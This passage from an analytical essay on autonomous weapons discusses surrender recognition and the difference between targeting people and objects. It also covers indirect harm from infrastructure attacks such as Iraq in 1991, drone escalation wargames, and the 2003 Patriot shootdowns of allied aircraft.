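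A sensor often can't detect what determines a person's status. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants them for personal gain, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking part in the fighting and soldiers are allowed to shoot him. The theft looks the same either way. A soldier laying down his rifle may move much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

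Sparrow (2015) argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that surrender is the hardest of these cases for a machine. Submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radars have distinctive features that make them easier to identify, and he thought a robot might even pick out infantry by searching for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. To recognise surrender, the robot would also have to notice that the soldier had dropped the gun, left cover and raised his hands, and then work out what he meant by it. On Sparrow's analysis, a person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable.

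Some people pretend to surrender. This is illegal, and soldiers are sometimes allowed to fire on an enemy if they have good reason to think he is faking. A robot that spared everyone with raised hands would be easy to fool, because enemies could raise their hands when it approached and pick up their rifles once it had gone. To detect this, the robot would have to judge whether people were sincere, and its mistakes would kill people who had really surrendered.

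This doesn't fully separate people from things, because the crews of vehicles surrender too. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag, or its crew announces the surrender by underwater telephone. A weapon that checks only for tanks will still fire on a tank whose crew has surrendered. But these signals are few and fairly standard, and Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly learn to recognise them. He also considered fitting military units with electronic beacons that would broadcast their surrender. Ships and tanks could easily carry one, but most militias wouldn't have them, and if machines recognised no other signal, a soldier who had lost his beacon couldn't surrender to them.

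The time between launch and impact also matters. A heavy torpedo can run for up to forty minutes. If the target surrenders while the torpedo is in the water, Sparrow regards the sinking as a tragedy but not a war crime, as long as the ship was a legitimate target and had given no sign of surrendering when the officer fired. He calls this keeping the weapon on a "tight leash". An undersea drone that hunts all military shipping across a wide area is on a "long leash", and nobody will have checked whether any particular ship it meets has surrendered. Sparrow could not decide whether using such a drone would be acceptable even if the risk were low. Both weapons attack ships, so his worry about the drone doesn't depend on whether its targets are people or things.

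### Tanks, hotels and trucks

Many objects change status as easily as people do. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. It can make that contribution in four ways:

| Basis | Example | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank or a warship | Little, while it remains in service |
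| Use | A hotel that is housing troops | The troops leave |
| Purpose (intended future use) | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | The enemy changes its plans |
| Location | A hill | The fighting moves elsewhere |

The hill, the hotel and the bridge are examples from the ICRC, which also describes a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A sensor that measures its shape or engine heat can't detect the change, because those measurements don't depend on who is inside or why. An attacker who wants to destroy the bridge has to know what the enemy intends. In this respect, hotels, bridges and requisitioned cars are more like people than like tanks, so objects include both stable and unstable targets.

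Things that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian things. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A weapon that looks for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Both weapons target objects, but the ICRC would allow only the anti-submarine weapon.

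Even a tank can stop being a lawful target. Once burnt out, it may keep its shape, but destroying it again gains nothing, so it no longer meets the legal test.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the checking a commander can do in advance. The law requires attackers to aim at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports a dispute over whether a whole class of targets can count as specific. The ICRC wants commanders to complete their legal assessment before they activate the weapon. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this is impossible, because the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object the weapon will strike, and nobody knows which object that is until the weapon finds it. If Sari is right, the machine has to do some of the checking. That might be tolerable if it only has to tell whether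 a shape is a warship, but much less so if it has to tell whether the army is still using a truck.

### Counting the harm

The practical argument also depends on who gets hurt when a weapon is wrong. We can combine the two considerations in a simple formula. Let "protected people" mean everyone whom attackers may not target, including civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The expected number of protected people whom a weapon harms is

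$$W = n\,[\,p\,b + (1-p)\,m\,]$$

where *n* is the number of attacks, *p* is the share of attacks correctly aimed at a lawful target, *b* is the average number of protected bystanders hurt in a correct attack, and *m* is the average number of protected people hurt in a mistaken one.

In this invented example, each weapon makes 20 attacks and *b* is 0.05, so one bystander is hurt for every 20 correct attacks.

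| What the weapon looks for | *p* | *m* | Calculation | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military radars | 0.95 | 0.5 | 20 × (0.0475 + 0.025) | 1.45 |
| Enemy fighters | 0.8 | 1 | 20 × (0.04 + 0.2) | 4.8 |
| Trucks that may be civilian | 0.8 | 3 | 20 × (0.04 + 0.6) | 12.8 |

The weapon that targets fighters harms more than three times as many protected people as the one that targets radars, as supporters of the harm claim would expect. But the weapon that targets trucks harms the most. It makes the same number of mistakes as the one that targets fighters, but its mistakes harm more people because a truck can hold a whole family. It would have to be right about 94% of the time to do no more harm than the weapon that targets fighters, and about 99% of the time to match the one that targets radars.

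Different numbers would produce a different ranking. Keeping *b* the same for every weapon probably understates the harm from those that attack equipment, since it usually takes a bigger explosion to destroy a truck than to kill one person. The formula also ignores the deaths of lawful targets, such as a warship's crew, which matter a great deal to anyone who accepts the dignity argument. And it leaves out people who suffer later because something they relied on no longer works.

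Still, the example rules out a simple version of the harm claim, that aiming at a thing is always safer. An object-directed weapon can be the best or the worst of the three, depending on which objects it targets and what surrounds them.

### Could machines learn to recognise people?

The practical argument depends on the current state of the technology. In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving platform, and he expected surrender to remain difficult to recognise for perhaps several decades. Machine learning has since improved, and Sari notes that it can now combine several data streams to recognise targets in more changeable surroundings.

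Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the law also requires less of a machine than critics suppose. In a war between uniformed armies, the machine has to recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a human soldier could, and he thinks machines can already do this. The law protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering has to make that intention clear, and the machine doesn't have to guess it. The usual gestures, such as putting down a weapon and raising both hands, also leave that person much less able to fight. A machine can check for these physical facts, and Wood says some existing systems already do.

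This is a good reply to part of Sparrow's argument. If people who surrender try to make it unmistakable, surrender should be one of the easier human actions to recognise. The reply works less well for the white flag, whose meaning varies between armies, and for feigned surrender. A machine could hold its fire whenever it saw raised hands. It would often be fooled, but an army loses less when a machine is fooled than when a soldier is.

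Wood's argument about the wounded relies on the rule that the law judges people by the information reasonably available to them. A pilot flying over a trench at speed can't hear an injured enemy screaming, as a soldier clearing it could, so the law doesn't expect the pilot to know he is wounded. Wood would make a similar allowance for a machine with limited sensors. He may be right that such an attack is lawful, but the wounded soldier who is shot still counts towards *W*.

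Fighters are harder to identify in civil wars because they may not wear uniforms. Wood suggests a machine could treat each person as a civilian until it detects them using a weapon in an attack. He admits it would miss a lookout, a person directing mortar fire by phone, or someone burying a bomb. An army that wanted to keep *p* high would have to accept those misses.

In his most challenging example, an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker can drop a guided bomb on the building or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The bomb would kill everyone. The drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be illegal if the drone were available.

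Because the bomb isn't autonomous, the example compares a machine that selects people with a human who selects a building, a choice commanders may really face. A real commander might also have a third option that Wood leaves out, such as waiting for a better moment. But if Wood's numbers were realistic, anyone concerned only with sparing civilians would have to prefer the machine that aims at people.

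Lundgren and Wood write that machine methods for identifying platforms, such as tanks, are generally more reliable than those for identifying humans and judging whether they are combatants. Wood also accepts that anti-tank weapons may strike farm or construction machinery, and that missiles which home in on radar signals may hit civilian radar stations. In his view, such weaknesses rule out particular uses of a weapon in particular places, whether it targets objects or people. That seems right as a reading of the law, but it is hard for commanders to apply, because they have to know each system's weaknesses and allow for them under pressure.

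Better evidence could settle much of this disagreement. The important comparison is between machines and human soldiers, the subject of Trabucco and Heller's article *Beyond the Ban*. A useful trial would show both the same scenes through the same sensors and give them the same time to react. The scenes should include wounded soldiers, people surrendering in different ways, people pretending to surrender, and civilians carrying tools. Some should come from places absent from the machine's training data, and a team should try to deceive the machine. The researchers would need to count the mistakes and record how many people each one would have hurt. If the machines did as well as the soldiers, the practical case against aiming them at people would be much weaker.

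How well a machine must perform is partly a moral question. Sparrow describes three possible standards. We could require a machine to match the record of actual soldiers, who are sometimes negligent, or to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort. Or we could demand near perfection, because people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked and there is no obvious upper limit to what a machine could perceive. Someone who cares only about reducing the number of deaths should accept a machine that matches actual soldiers, while someone concerned with rights will probably want a higher standard.

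A trial also couldn't show how often armies would use such a weapon once they trusted it. Some states say that AI will help to protect civilians, but Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* reports that the pattern so far has been more attacks, with little human evaluation. It describes software that generates targets, not autonomous weapons, and Article 36 campaigns against such software. The concern is still reasonable, because *n* matters in the formula as much as *p* does. Suppose better software raises *p* for the weapon aimed at fighters from 0.8 to 0.9. With 20 attacks, *W* falls from 4.8 to 2.9. If the improvement leads the army to make 40 attacks, *W* rises to 5.8.

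## How damage to things reaches people

A weapon that hits only the right objects can still harm people who were nowhere near them. Suppose an army takes over part of a civilian ferry to carry troops to an island, and an autonomous weapon sinks it. The ferry was a lawful target and the weapon recognised it correctly. The sinking can still harm people by five routes:

1. Crew and passengers are inside the object, so the explosion or the flooding that destroys it may kill them too.
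2. Dockworkers and people in small boats are close enough for the blast, debris or burning fuel to reach them.
3. Islanders depend on the service that the ferry provides. Once it stops, the clinic runs short of insulin, and the harm grows until somebody finds another boat.
4. The owner, the crew's families and the company's lenders depend on the ferry's value. They lose income or repayments even if they live hundreds of miles away.
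5. The enemy may retaliate by shelling a port. Governments may also use force more readily when they think that only machines are at risk.

A sensor aimed at the ferry might detect people on deck or on the quay, but it can't detect how much insulin the clinic has left, who lent the company money or what the enemy's generals will do next.

Lost income usually matters less than lost lives, although a fishing family without savings may go hungry if it loses its boat. Financial losses can also spread through markets to people with no connection to the damaged object. The law of war mostly does not account for these financial losses, because the rule of proportionality covers only civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects.

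The loss of a service can kill far more people than the attack that caused it. The example lawyers and military planners discuss most is the bombing of Iraq's electricity supply.

### Iraq in 1991

In January and February 1991, a US-led coalition bombed Iraq to drive its army out of Kuwait. The coalition attacked the power system because Iraq's air defences and military communications relied on it. *Limiting Attacks on Dual-Use Facilities Performing Indispensable Civilian Functions* (Shue and Wippman, 2002) mentions a policy of hitting switching stations instead of generating stations, so that Iraq could restore its supply after the war. *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (Robinson and Nohle, 2016) reports that the bombing still cut Iraq's power capacity to 15% of its pre-war level.

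Iraq used electricity to purify and pump its drinking water and to treat its sewage. Without reliable power, treatment plants in Baghdad and the south stopped working and discharged raw sewage into the rivers, which contaminated the water supply. A Harvard team that studied conditions that spring reported "epidemic" levels of cholera and typhoid, along with acute malnutrition. Food and vaccines spoiled without refrigeration, and hospitals treated the growing number of patients with erratic power from back-up generators.

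In October 1991 a group of researchers called the International Study Team concluded that Iraq's water and sewage systems had failed mainly because of an erratic electricity supply and shortages of spare parts and chlorine. Direct physical damage from bombing was "only a minor factor", in a passage quoted by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq. A United Nations trade embargo, in force since August 1990, had made parts and chemicals hard to import, so the power cuts weren't the only cause.

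The Harvard team forecast that at least 170,000 children under five would die over the next year from the delayed effects of the bombing, according to a June 1991 press report in the Global Policy Forum's archive. Nobody counted the resulting deaths one by one, and the forecast's accuracy depended on how quickly Iraq could repair its services.

In *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (1993), Beth Osborne Daponte, a demographer who had worked at the US Census Bureau, estimated how many Iraqis would have died in an ordinary year and how many more died because of the war. She divided these excess deaths into those caused directly by the fighting, by the violence that followed, and by the effects of ruined infrastructure on health. She attributed about 111,000 deaths to the health effects, and only about 3,500 civilian deaths directly to the war. Drawing on her work,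 Conetta accepted nearly the same figure for direct civilian deaths in *The Wages of War* (2003).

A small error in the assumed normal death rate can change an estimate of excess deaths by thousands. In a hypothetical country of 18 million people, a normal rate of 8 deaths per 1,000 people would mean 144,000 deaths a year. If 252,000 people died in a year of war, the excess would be 108,000. But if the normal rate was really 9 per 1,000, the excess would be only 90,000.

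A third figure, 70,000 deaths from the loss of electricity, appears in both Shue and Wippman's article and Robinson and Nohle's. Both articles rely on a 1997 paper by James Crawford, a US Navy commander, who took the number from a January 1992 magazine article about the work of William Arkin of Greenpeace. An analysis hosted by the Danish Peace Academy cites the same magazine article. All of these sources repeat one estimate, so they don't confirm each other.

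The hardest part is deciding which deaths to blame on the power cuts, because the embargo, the uprisings after the war and the Iraqi government's own choices also harmed people's health. W. Hays Parks, an American government expert on the law of war, argued that power plants stayed broken so long partly because Saddam Hussein gave repairs a low priority and used civilian suffering to turn world opinion against sanctions.

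These disputes rule out a precise figure, but they matter less to the comparison with direct deaths. Even if the power cuts caused only a tenth of the 111,000 deaths, they would have killed about three times as many civilians as the fighting did.

### Which indirect harms an attacker must count

Lawyers call these later harms *reverberating effects*, meaning results that an attack doesn't cause directly and immediately. Counting disease that appears months later as expected harm can change whether an attack is proportionate.

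Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Robinson and Nohle, who were legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue that this harm includes what civilians suffer indirectly when an attack damages objects, if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, and sets no limit in time or distance. The diplomats who negotiated it in the 1970s rejected proposals to count only harm close to the target. In 2006, states also agreed that the foreseeable effects of unexploded munitions were relevant to proportionality, though those munitions may injure people years later.

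The international lawyer Christopher Greenwood argued in 2002 that commanders should consider only the risk from unexploded munitions during an attack and in the hours afterwards. The long-term risk depends on too many things a commander can't assess, such as when civilians will return and whether anyone will clear the area. Kenneth Rizer, a US Air Force officer, worried that there would be no obvious point at which to stop counting. Both concerns are reasonable, but a cut-off after a few hours would exclude nearly all the deaths from contaminated water in Iraq.

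Gillard's paper for Chatham House (2018), *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, offers a test with two parts. The harm must be something that would not happen without the attack, and a reasonable person in the attacker's position must have been able to foresee it. There is one exclusion, for harm that results from somebody else's conduct and not from the attack's physical effects. The test gives these results:

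| Expected harm | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A power station's destruction stops water purification, and civilians die of disease | Yes |
| Sanctions prevent repairs to a damaged water plant, so more civilians fall ill | Yes |
| The enemy executes prisoners in retaliation for the attack | No |
| Children lose their only school because soldiers used it as a communications centre and the attacker destroyed it | Not by itself |

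The treaty requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but doesn't require the harm to be direct, so the number of steps between the attack and the harm doesn't decide whether the harm counts. The number of steps can affect how much weight the commander gives the harm, since harm at the end of a long chain of events is often less likely to happen. Gillard would give little weight to hoped-for repairs, because war is too unpredictable, and no meaningful weight to possible help from aid agencies.

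Greenwood read "expected" harm as harm that is more likely than not. Robinson and Nohle reply that a harm with a 40% chance of happening is still foreseeable. This seems right, because a commander who ignored a 40% chance of an epidemic would be reckless. Robinson and Nohle also hold attackers to the standard of a reasonable commander, who should know more than a member of the public about how water systems depend on electricity.

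It is unclear whether anyone applied that standard in 1991. The head of the Red Cross delegation in Baghdad was "absolutely sure" that no Pentagon planner had calculated what the bombing would do to drinking water. The political scientist Norman Finkelstein complained that nobody produced evidence for this claim, according to a message in the archive of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq. A study for the US Air Force, quoted by Shue and Wippman, found that the coalition had to some degree intended civilian hardship, to put pressure on the government. If so, at least some planners foresaw part of the harm, and the doctrine of double effect would not excuse them for it. Later commanders have less excuse for being surprised by such harm, because they know what happened in Iraq.

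The remaining disagreement is mostly about *dual-use* objects, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Gillard counts the deaths that follow when a power station stops supplying a hospital, but not the loss of the civilian service itself. Robinson and Nohle report considerable support among states and scholars for counting that loss too. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, point out that international law has no such category, although militaries often use the label to justify attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) suggests focusing on the attack's purposes instead, because the law on dual-purpose attacks is more developed.

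### What a machine would need to know

An autonomous weapon that recognises transformers by their shape could not make Gillard's assessment. One transformer might supply a barracks and an identical one a waterworks. Estimating the harm from destroying either would require information about where its power goes, whether the waterworks has a generator, how much fuel and chlorine is left, and whether engineers can get parts. None of this is visible from the air. A program that disconnects infected hospital computers has a similar problem, since it may detect an infection but have no information about what the computer does for patients.

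Planners could do some of the work in advance by studying the grid and putting the important transformers on a list of forbidden targets. The weapon could then search among the rest. INEW, an international network that campaigns against explosive weapons in towns, notes that knock-on effects are probably easier to assess before a planned attack, when there is time to consult technical experts.

The list may soon be out of date, partly because of what the weapon has already destroyed. A city with ten interchangeable substations might need four of them to keep its water running. Destroying the first six leaves the water supply intact, but destroying the seventh cuts it off. The seventh may look exactly like the others, so a weapon that examined each one separately would go on to destroy it. Several weapons working independently could also cut off the water, even if each was programmed to destroy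 only two substations.

Shue and Wippman want attackers to consider such cumulative effects. Gillard doubts that a series of individually lawful attacks can be legally disproportionate when added together, unless they form a single operation. But she says that earlier damage makes further damage more serious, so a commander should consider what happened to the first six substations before attacking the seventh.

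A system with a live model of the grid, hospital records and repair reports might still predict the consequences better than a tired officer with ten minutes to decide. But it would have to assess a city's needs, which is much harder than recognising a transformer. On Gillard's account, an attacker who has more information than the law requires must use it, so an army that bought such a system would also have a duty to use its predictions.

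### Responsibility at a distance

An attacker may reasonably give less weight to a harm because it is unlikely, but not because it is distant. Someone who poisons a reservoir is no less guilty because the water runs through twenty miles of pipe before anyone drinks it. People may naturally feel that an attacker is less responsible for a child who dies of cholera in June than for one who dies in an explosion in January, but part of this feeling is about probability. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the final harm has about a 66% chance of happening. If each has a 50% chance, the final harm has about a 6% chance.

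Other people's choices are a better reason to hesitate. If Saddam Hussein could have repaired the waterworks and chose not to, he deserves much of the blame for the deaths that followed. This doesn't necessarily make the bombers less to blame, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same death. A planner who knows that a ruler neglects repairs should expect a power cut to kill more people.

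Retaliation is different because the enemy chooses to inflict new harm. Gillard's exclusion of retaliation makes sense as a legal rule, because otherwise a government could make its bases illegal to attack by threatening to shoot hostages whenever someone bombed them. A decent commander would still consider the risk to the hostages before attacking.

Letting a machine choose the target adds another step between the commander's decision and the harm. By itself, this step shouldn't excuse the commander, just as miles of pipe don't excuse someone who poisons a water supply. It matters only if it makes the harm harder to foresee, and then the commander needs a good reason for using a weapon with unforeseeable effects.

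### Can money replace what a weapon destroys?

The case for attacking things often rests on the idea that owners can rebuild or accept compensation, while nobody can compensate the dead. In 2000 the US Air Force colonel Charles Dunlap made a similar argument when he proposed using "ruinous force not upon people ... but upon objects", sparing even enemy soldiers where possible. He wanted to threaten a hostile society's way of life by bombing kinds of civilian property that the law now protects.

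The philosopher Henry Shue and the lawyer David Wippman, by contrast, argue for greater protection of some objects. They compare two imaginary countries, Able and Baker. Able has one power plant for civilians and another for its army. An attacker may not target the civilian plant, and must count any damage to it as civilian harm when bombing the military plant next door. Baker has a single plant that supplies everyone. Because the army uses it, the whole plant becomes a military objective, and on a permissive reading of the law, damage to it doesn't count as civilian harm. Baker's civilians would lose as much electricity as Able's, but they get less protection because their country has one plant instead of two.

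Counting indirect and cumulative harm would help Baker's civilians, but Shue and Wippman think it wouldn't help enough. Under proportionality, commanders must weigh unlike things, such as water and radar coverage, and they can nearly always claim that the military advantage is greater. Shue and Wippman therefore propose a stricter test for attacks on objects that civilians need for survival. The attack would require a *compelling* military advantage, and the expected harm would still have to be proportionate to it. If an enemy radar runs on the same electricity as a hospital, the attacker should normally target the radar rather than the power supply.

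Their proposal doesn't count against every autonomous weapon. A munition that homes in on radar signals attacks the radar without cutting off the hospital's power, which is roughly what they recommend. A weapon that searches for transformers would be much harder to justify, even though it also acts only on things.

Dunlap is closer to Shue and Wippman than his advice about ruinous force suggests, because he too would spare objects that are "genuinely indispensable" to civilian survival. His reasons were partly practical, including the fear that pictures of dying civilians would turn the American public against a war. His exception shows the weakness of the argument from compensation. Money can replace a yacht because its owner can live without it in the meantime, but rebuilding a waterworks doesn't help people who have already died without it.

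The wait for a replacement may therefore matter more to people than its price. In its 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO sometimes dropped carbon-graphite filaments on electrical equipment to cut the power temporarily, partly to limit long-term harm to civilians. Bombs had destroyed the same kind of equipment in Iraq, but people in Yugoslavia could get their electricity back much sooner.

The word "compelling" in Shue and Wippman's test is vague, and the test might lead a government to connect its air defences to a hospital's power supply to make them safer from attack. Shue and Wippman admit that sparing power stations altogether could prolong some wars, so they don't propose a complete ban. Still, they seem right that an object's price is a poor guide to how much its loss will hurt people.

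### Retaliation and escalation

Uncrewed machines can lower or raise the risk of a wider war. A government has less reason to take revenge when it loses a machine with no one aboard, but it may also send such machines on missions for which it would not risk a crew. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force because doing so seems less risky.

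In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested how teams respond to the loss of an aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them a crisis involving two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia. In the scenario, Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

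All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike in retaliation, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that lost a crew. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats and shows of force. Some players joked about the loss, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

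Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar story to 158 American military officers and asked them to choose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the lost aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued. Deaths alone therefore don't explain the difference.

Real incidents fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

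These results suggest that destroying an empty machine is less provocative than killing a crew, which supports the harm claim. But the participants were American, and the drones had remote human operators. The experiments also start after someone has sent the aircraft. In an earlier version of his paper, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to use force more often but limit escalation in each crisis. In the later version, he adds that leaders who expect a mild response may be more willing to shoot drones down. If drones halved the chance that an incident would escalate but tripled the number of incidents, the expected number of escalations would rise by 50%.

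*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia between forces that relied heavily on autonomous systems. To signal resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces might be better at deterring an enemy, perhaps because putting people in danger shows greater commitment.

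This doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg's findings. His teams had half an hour to decide that losing a drone didn't justify a war, whereas an automatic system might have returned fire before anyone could discuss it. One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommended testing more scenarios. A useful experiment would combine the two designs. Some teams would lose a crewed aircraft and others a drone. In each group, some teams would control their own weapons and others would have weapons that returned fire automatically. Researchers could then see whether people still show restraint over a lost drone when machines respond first.

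## Anti-materiel weapons and the people inside or near the target

In May 1943 an American air-dropped torpedo called Fido went into combat against German submarines in the Atlantic. It listened for a submarine and steered itself towards the noise. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, counts it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) as the first mass-produced American weapon that handled part of an attack by itself. He finds the eight decades of experience since then reassuring. Most of these weapons attack things, so their record is probably the best evidence on the harm claim. But Fido's targets had crews aboard, as many targets do today.

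### How the main types work

| Weapon | What sets off an attack | Last human decision | People inside the target | People near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun, such as Phalanx | A radar track of something approaching fast | Switching on automatic mode, though a supervisor can stop it | None in a missile, but aircraft have pilots | Few at sea, more around a base on land |
| Radar-hunting munition, such as Harpy | A radar transmission | Launch | Sometimes, if the radar is on a vehicle or ship | Usually the radar's operators |
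| Sensor-fuzed anti-armour munition | A vehicle's heat and shape | Choosing a group of vehicles | Usually a crew | Other soldiers, and sometimes civilians |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Usually weight | Laying the mine | Nearly always | Anyone else on the road |
| Interceptor drone | A drone in flight | Choosing the target, or only launching | None | Anyone under the falling debris |

Close-in guns are a ship's last defence against missiles. The US Navy, quoted in Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), describes Phalanx as able to search for a target, evaluate it, track it, fire and check the result autonomously. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, reports that several comparable weapons need about six seconds from detecting a target to attacking it. A supervisor can stop the gun in theory, but six seconds is hardly enough to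 read a screen and think. This matters far more if a helicopter with people aboard is approaching than if the only thing approaching is a missile.

Harpy takes off from a ground vehicle and can search for enemy radars for hours. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that a person takes part in all target acquisition and that its current systems have no loitering mode. But the company's promotional material described Harpy as autonomously "detecting, engaging and destroying emitting enemy radar". Baker's worry that outsiders can't tell how much a machine decided for itself applies here too.

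The American CBU-105 bomb glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to select an armoured vehicle and attack it. One bomb can cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. US forces used it in Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon calls the bomb semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles, although nobody chooses which vehicle each skeet will hit.

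Work's history includes two other object-directed weapons, and the Pentagon accepted one and rejected the other because of what else might be in the area. He thinks the Captor mine, one of Canning's precedents, was extremely unlikely to hit the wrong target, because it lay in deep water, away from civilians, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small munition for finding missile launchers, could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles of land for anything that matched its target library. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it, because leaders worried that it would attack the wrong things, especially over larger areas or longer searches.

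The ICRC reports that supervised weapons mostly attack objects that are military by nature, away from civilians, which fits this pattern. Armed forces also keep many of these weapons fixed in one place and sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out. Mines are the exception, and the ICRC calls their humanitarian results unacceptable.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air-defence systems are "not used against human targets", according to a British parliamentary briefing quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control*. But they can attack aircraft with people aboard, and in 2003 one killed three allied airmen.

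The American Patriot system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded air, so when the US Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Engineers later adapted Patriot to attack ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army therefore gave Patriot more autonomy as its main targets changed from aircraft with pilots to missiles without them, which put into practice the claim that autonomy is more acceptable against things than against people, whether or not anyone thought of it that way.

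Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their system sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

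The British inquiry found a long list of causes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004):

- Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The device that should have answered the challenge had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning.
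- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was flying nearby.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

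The inquiry also blamed "autonomous" operation, by which it meant that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters. A human crew decided to fire. US Central Command concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then tried to add a safeguard by putting the launchers on standby while leaving Patriot in automatic mode, so that somebody would have to check again before a missile could launch. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile flew towards the nonexistent target, searched for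 it with its own sensor, and found a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries.

Patriot also did what the Army wanted it to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The crews certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth, and none harmed coalition forces.

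Patriot's accident rate is very different when measured per flight than when measured per engagement. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down two of them, or roughly one in 20,500. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, and two of those engagements, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, as they did here, a system that misidentifies very few of the aircraft it detects can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires.

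Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but this information wasn't included in the training. The Army's inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

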